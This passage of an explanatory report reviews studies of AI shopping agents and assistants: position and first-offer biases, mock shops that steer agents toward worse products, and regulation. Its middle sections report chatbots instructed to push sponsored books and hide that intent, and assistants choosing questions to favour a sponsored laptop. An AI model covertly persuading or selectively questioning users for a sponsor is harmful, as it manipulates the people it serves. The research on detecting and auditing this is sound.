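In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that position had a large effect on AI agents' choices, even though the effort of scrolling, which explains much of the effect in people, shouldn't matter much to software. They built a mock shop that showed eight products, such as fitness watches or staplers, in two rows of four, with everything an agent needed in one screenshot. For each of eight product categories, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts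 and labels across 500 versions of the page.

The second column below compares a product in the top row with an identical one directly beneath it. The last two columns show how a label changes the agent's chance of choosing a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Model | Advantage of the top row | Favoured columns | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
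| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 times as likely | Second and third | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 times as likely | First | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 times as likely | Third and fourth | 7.9% | 42.6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain ranked list without pictures. The best position on the page could also change with a model update. The preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release that replaced it favored the top.

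The agents generally responded sensibly to price and ratings, but GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. A person who delegates a purchase might therefore pay slightly more for an identical product.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents for customers exchanged messages with agents for restaurants or contractors. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, favored the third business, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

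Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Unlike search results, offers arrive one by one, so an agent can accept the first acceptable offer before seeing the others. The customer loses nothing if the later offers are no better. But if agents behave this way in real markets, a restaurant may gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices.

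Having more options also made the agents' choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. The decline resembles choice overload, but it probably stems more from the first-offer bias than from anything like regret.

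### Newer models in shops that steer

Results from 2026 suggest that a simple preference for the first option is now found mainly in weaker models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small open models picked the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23 were less influenced by order, and more capable models chose more consistently on price and quality.

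The models' choices differed, however. From the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4's choices cost an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's cost $393. An extra point of review score was worth about $107 in GPT-5.4's choices and $500 in those of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. Kireyev's highest comparable estimate for human travellers was around $61. For some travellers, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the order of the hotels.

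Choosing between two or three hotels is much easier than searching through a shop. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents in nine mock marketplaces where exactly one product best met the user's request. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version that favoured other products through eight common techniques, including sponsored places, a biased default order and late disclosure of costs. Both versions contained the same products and accurate information. Across five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3), agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version that favoured other products.

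GPT-5.6 Sol did best, falling from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues also switched on one technique at a time in their general retail shop, using this model with little reasoning:

| Technique | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored places | 63% |
| Biased default order | 75% |
| Late disclosure of costs | 83% |
| Scarcity and popularity messages | 98% |
| All eight techniques | 52% |

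The techniques that determine what an agent sees first did the most harm. Scarcity messages such as "only two left", which worried the CMA on hotel sites, barely affected the agent.

With all eight techniques switched on, high reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 52% to 90%. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products over 88 pages, the same high-reasoning agent found the best product 90% of the time in the neutral shop and in none of 50 attempts in the steering shop. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

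Another test moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Agents opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. In Expedia searches with randomly ordered results, by contrast, position had little or no effect on whether people booked a hotel once they had opened its page. The agents may have bought the product more often because they stopped looking sooner and compared it with fewer rivals.

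These results come from a deliberate stress test in which the favoured products never included the best one. The test counted a close second as a failure, just like a terrible choice, so the percentages don't show how much money users would lose. The newest OpenAI model in the test dates from July 2026, while Dots launched with the later GPT-6 Astra. Still, the evidence suggests that a capable agent can compare a handful of visible hotels fairly well but may rely on the shop's order when there are thousands.

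Agents may also be swayed by what other agents choose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab experiment for 13 models, which read songs' lyrics and recommended the ones they liked. Even with the songs in random order, seeing earlier agents' recommendation counts shifted the models' choices about nine times as much as download counts had shifted people's in the original experiment, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The comparison is rough because people had heard the music, but it suggests that popularity counts could create a stronger feedback loop when agents do the shopping. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favoured well-known brands, although product quality mattered more than list position.

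### Can the assistant steer the person?

A company that controls an assistant can have it argue for a product, so it doesn't need to rely on the order of a list. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly selected fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

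The last column shows how accurately readers could name the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
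| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so position had little effect here and persuasion had a large one. Results were similar for all five models. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so a reader who checked each sentence might find nothing untrue. More often, they wrote at length about the sponsored book and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added doubts about them.

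Labels and a warning helped more people notice the promotion, but the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the advertising.

If that is right, a disclosure about the chatbot's instructions might work better than a label on a product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such disclosures in the UK with a chatbot that argued for a position on a public issue. One version quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion, but nobody has shown that it would do so for shopping.

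It's less clear that the e-book readers ended up worse off. Each reader could keep the chosen book or take $1 instead, and the persuasion groups kept theirs about as often as the others. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. The sponsored books also came from a catalogue search based on the reader's request, so they may have suited the reader reasonably well. A bad mortgage or an overpriced flight could cost a consumer much more than a poorly chosen e-book.

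An assistant can also steer shoppers through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop is light but has a short battery life. An assistant that asks only how much weight matters won't learn whether the shopper needs a long battery life. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this kind of steering with simulated shoppers. Questions chosen to favour the sponsored product raised its share of 40 choices from 40% to 70%, leaving 12 shoppers worse off and none better off.

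Users have some defence against biased assistants. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short extra request from the user removed the effect of instructions to favour sponsored products in all 12 models it tested, except where the sponsored products were harmful. This could help people who suspect an assistant of bias, but only 22% of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any.

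### Checking an answer that has no list

Someone who sees a hotel ranked ninth can open its listing and ask why it wasn't first. If a chatbot suggests only one hotel, the user can't see which others it compared, or whether it compared any. The suggestion may also depend on earlier conversations and the exact wording of the request.

An auditor can still learn something by repeating the same conversation many times. Suppose a hotel pays commission, and the auditor can compare the assistant with and without an instruction to consider commission. If the assistant suggests the hotel in 30% of conversations with the instruction and 20% without it, the sample-size formula for shopping tests gives about 290 conversations per version to detect the difference. Software can run those in an afternoon, so this part may be easier than testing a shop with real customers.

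However, the auditor would need the company's cooperation to remove the instruction, and would have to examine complete conversations and the instructions behind them, not only the final suggestion. In the laptop example, the recommendation could follow from the user's answers, while the bias would be in the question the assistant didn't ask.

### When an agent can read every option

Buyers could gain a lot if agents read everything. In the earlier example of three hotels, a traveller who saw hotel A first stopped there, because looking at the better hotel B took effort equivalent to €4. An agent that can inspect a hotel for a cent would book B regardless of the order in which it saw the hotels. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90% of the time with 2,112 products in a neutral shop, which suggests that such gains are possible in practice, since few people would compare that many laptops.

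Li and colleagues also showed that better software around the model can recover much of this benefit in a shop that steers. Their software made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. In the large catalogue, this raised the success rate from zero to 80%, while putting similar advice in the agent's instructions raised it to only 13%. The extra checking slows each purchase, and Steele reports that some retailers ban AI agents.

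Sellers will also adapt. If an agent reads every listing, sellers could compete on the wording of their sales pitches instead of their position on the page. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of their tests, once by almost 24 percentage points.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the value of such wording by raising a product's price until the agent chose it only half the time over an otherwise matched rival. At equal prices, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. With the most valuable wording, a seller could charge about €121 for headphones that compete with a similar pair at €100. Most of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o.

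Shops and directories could make such tactics less effective. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how agents choose software tools, recommends giving agents structured facts without sales language and randomising the order of listings. As on a choice screen, random order would be fairer to sellers but would not help any single agent choose better.

### What regulators have said

American guidance on assistants mostly extends the old rule that people should be able to recognise an advertisement. In 2013, FTC staff told search engines that a voice assistant reading out results should disclose advertising audibly. In a 2023 blog post, they added that people should know if an AI product is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Both are staff guidance and don't create new law.

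Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, generally requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That wouldn't have helped the e-book readers, who knew they were using a chatbot. The EU's existing ban on hidden paid results is more relevant, because it covers payment for prominence and the law's definition of ranking applies whatever technology is used. A company would probably break the ban if its chatbot answered a request for a hotel with a paid suggestion and didn't disclose the payment.

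Disclosure is a weaker remedy when the assistant keeps arguing for a product labelled as sponsored. The proposed Digital Fairness Act's general ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers seems broad enough to cover a shop's chatbot, even one that labels sponsored products. A regulator would still have to show that a particular conversation was manipulation and not just good salesmanship. An experiment like the one with e-books could provide some of that evidence by comparing the same chatbot with and without its sales instructions.

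In the UK, the CMA's proposed fair-ranking requirement for Google would apply even when an AI-generated answer names only one business.
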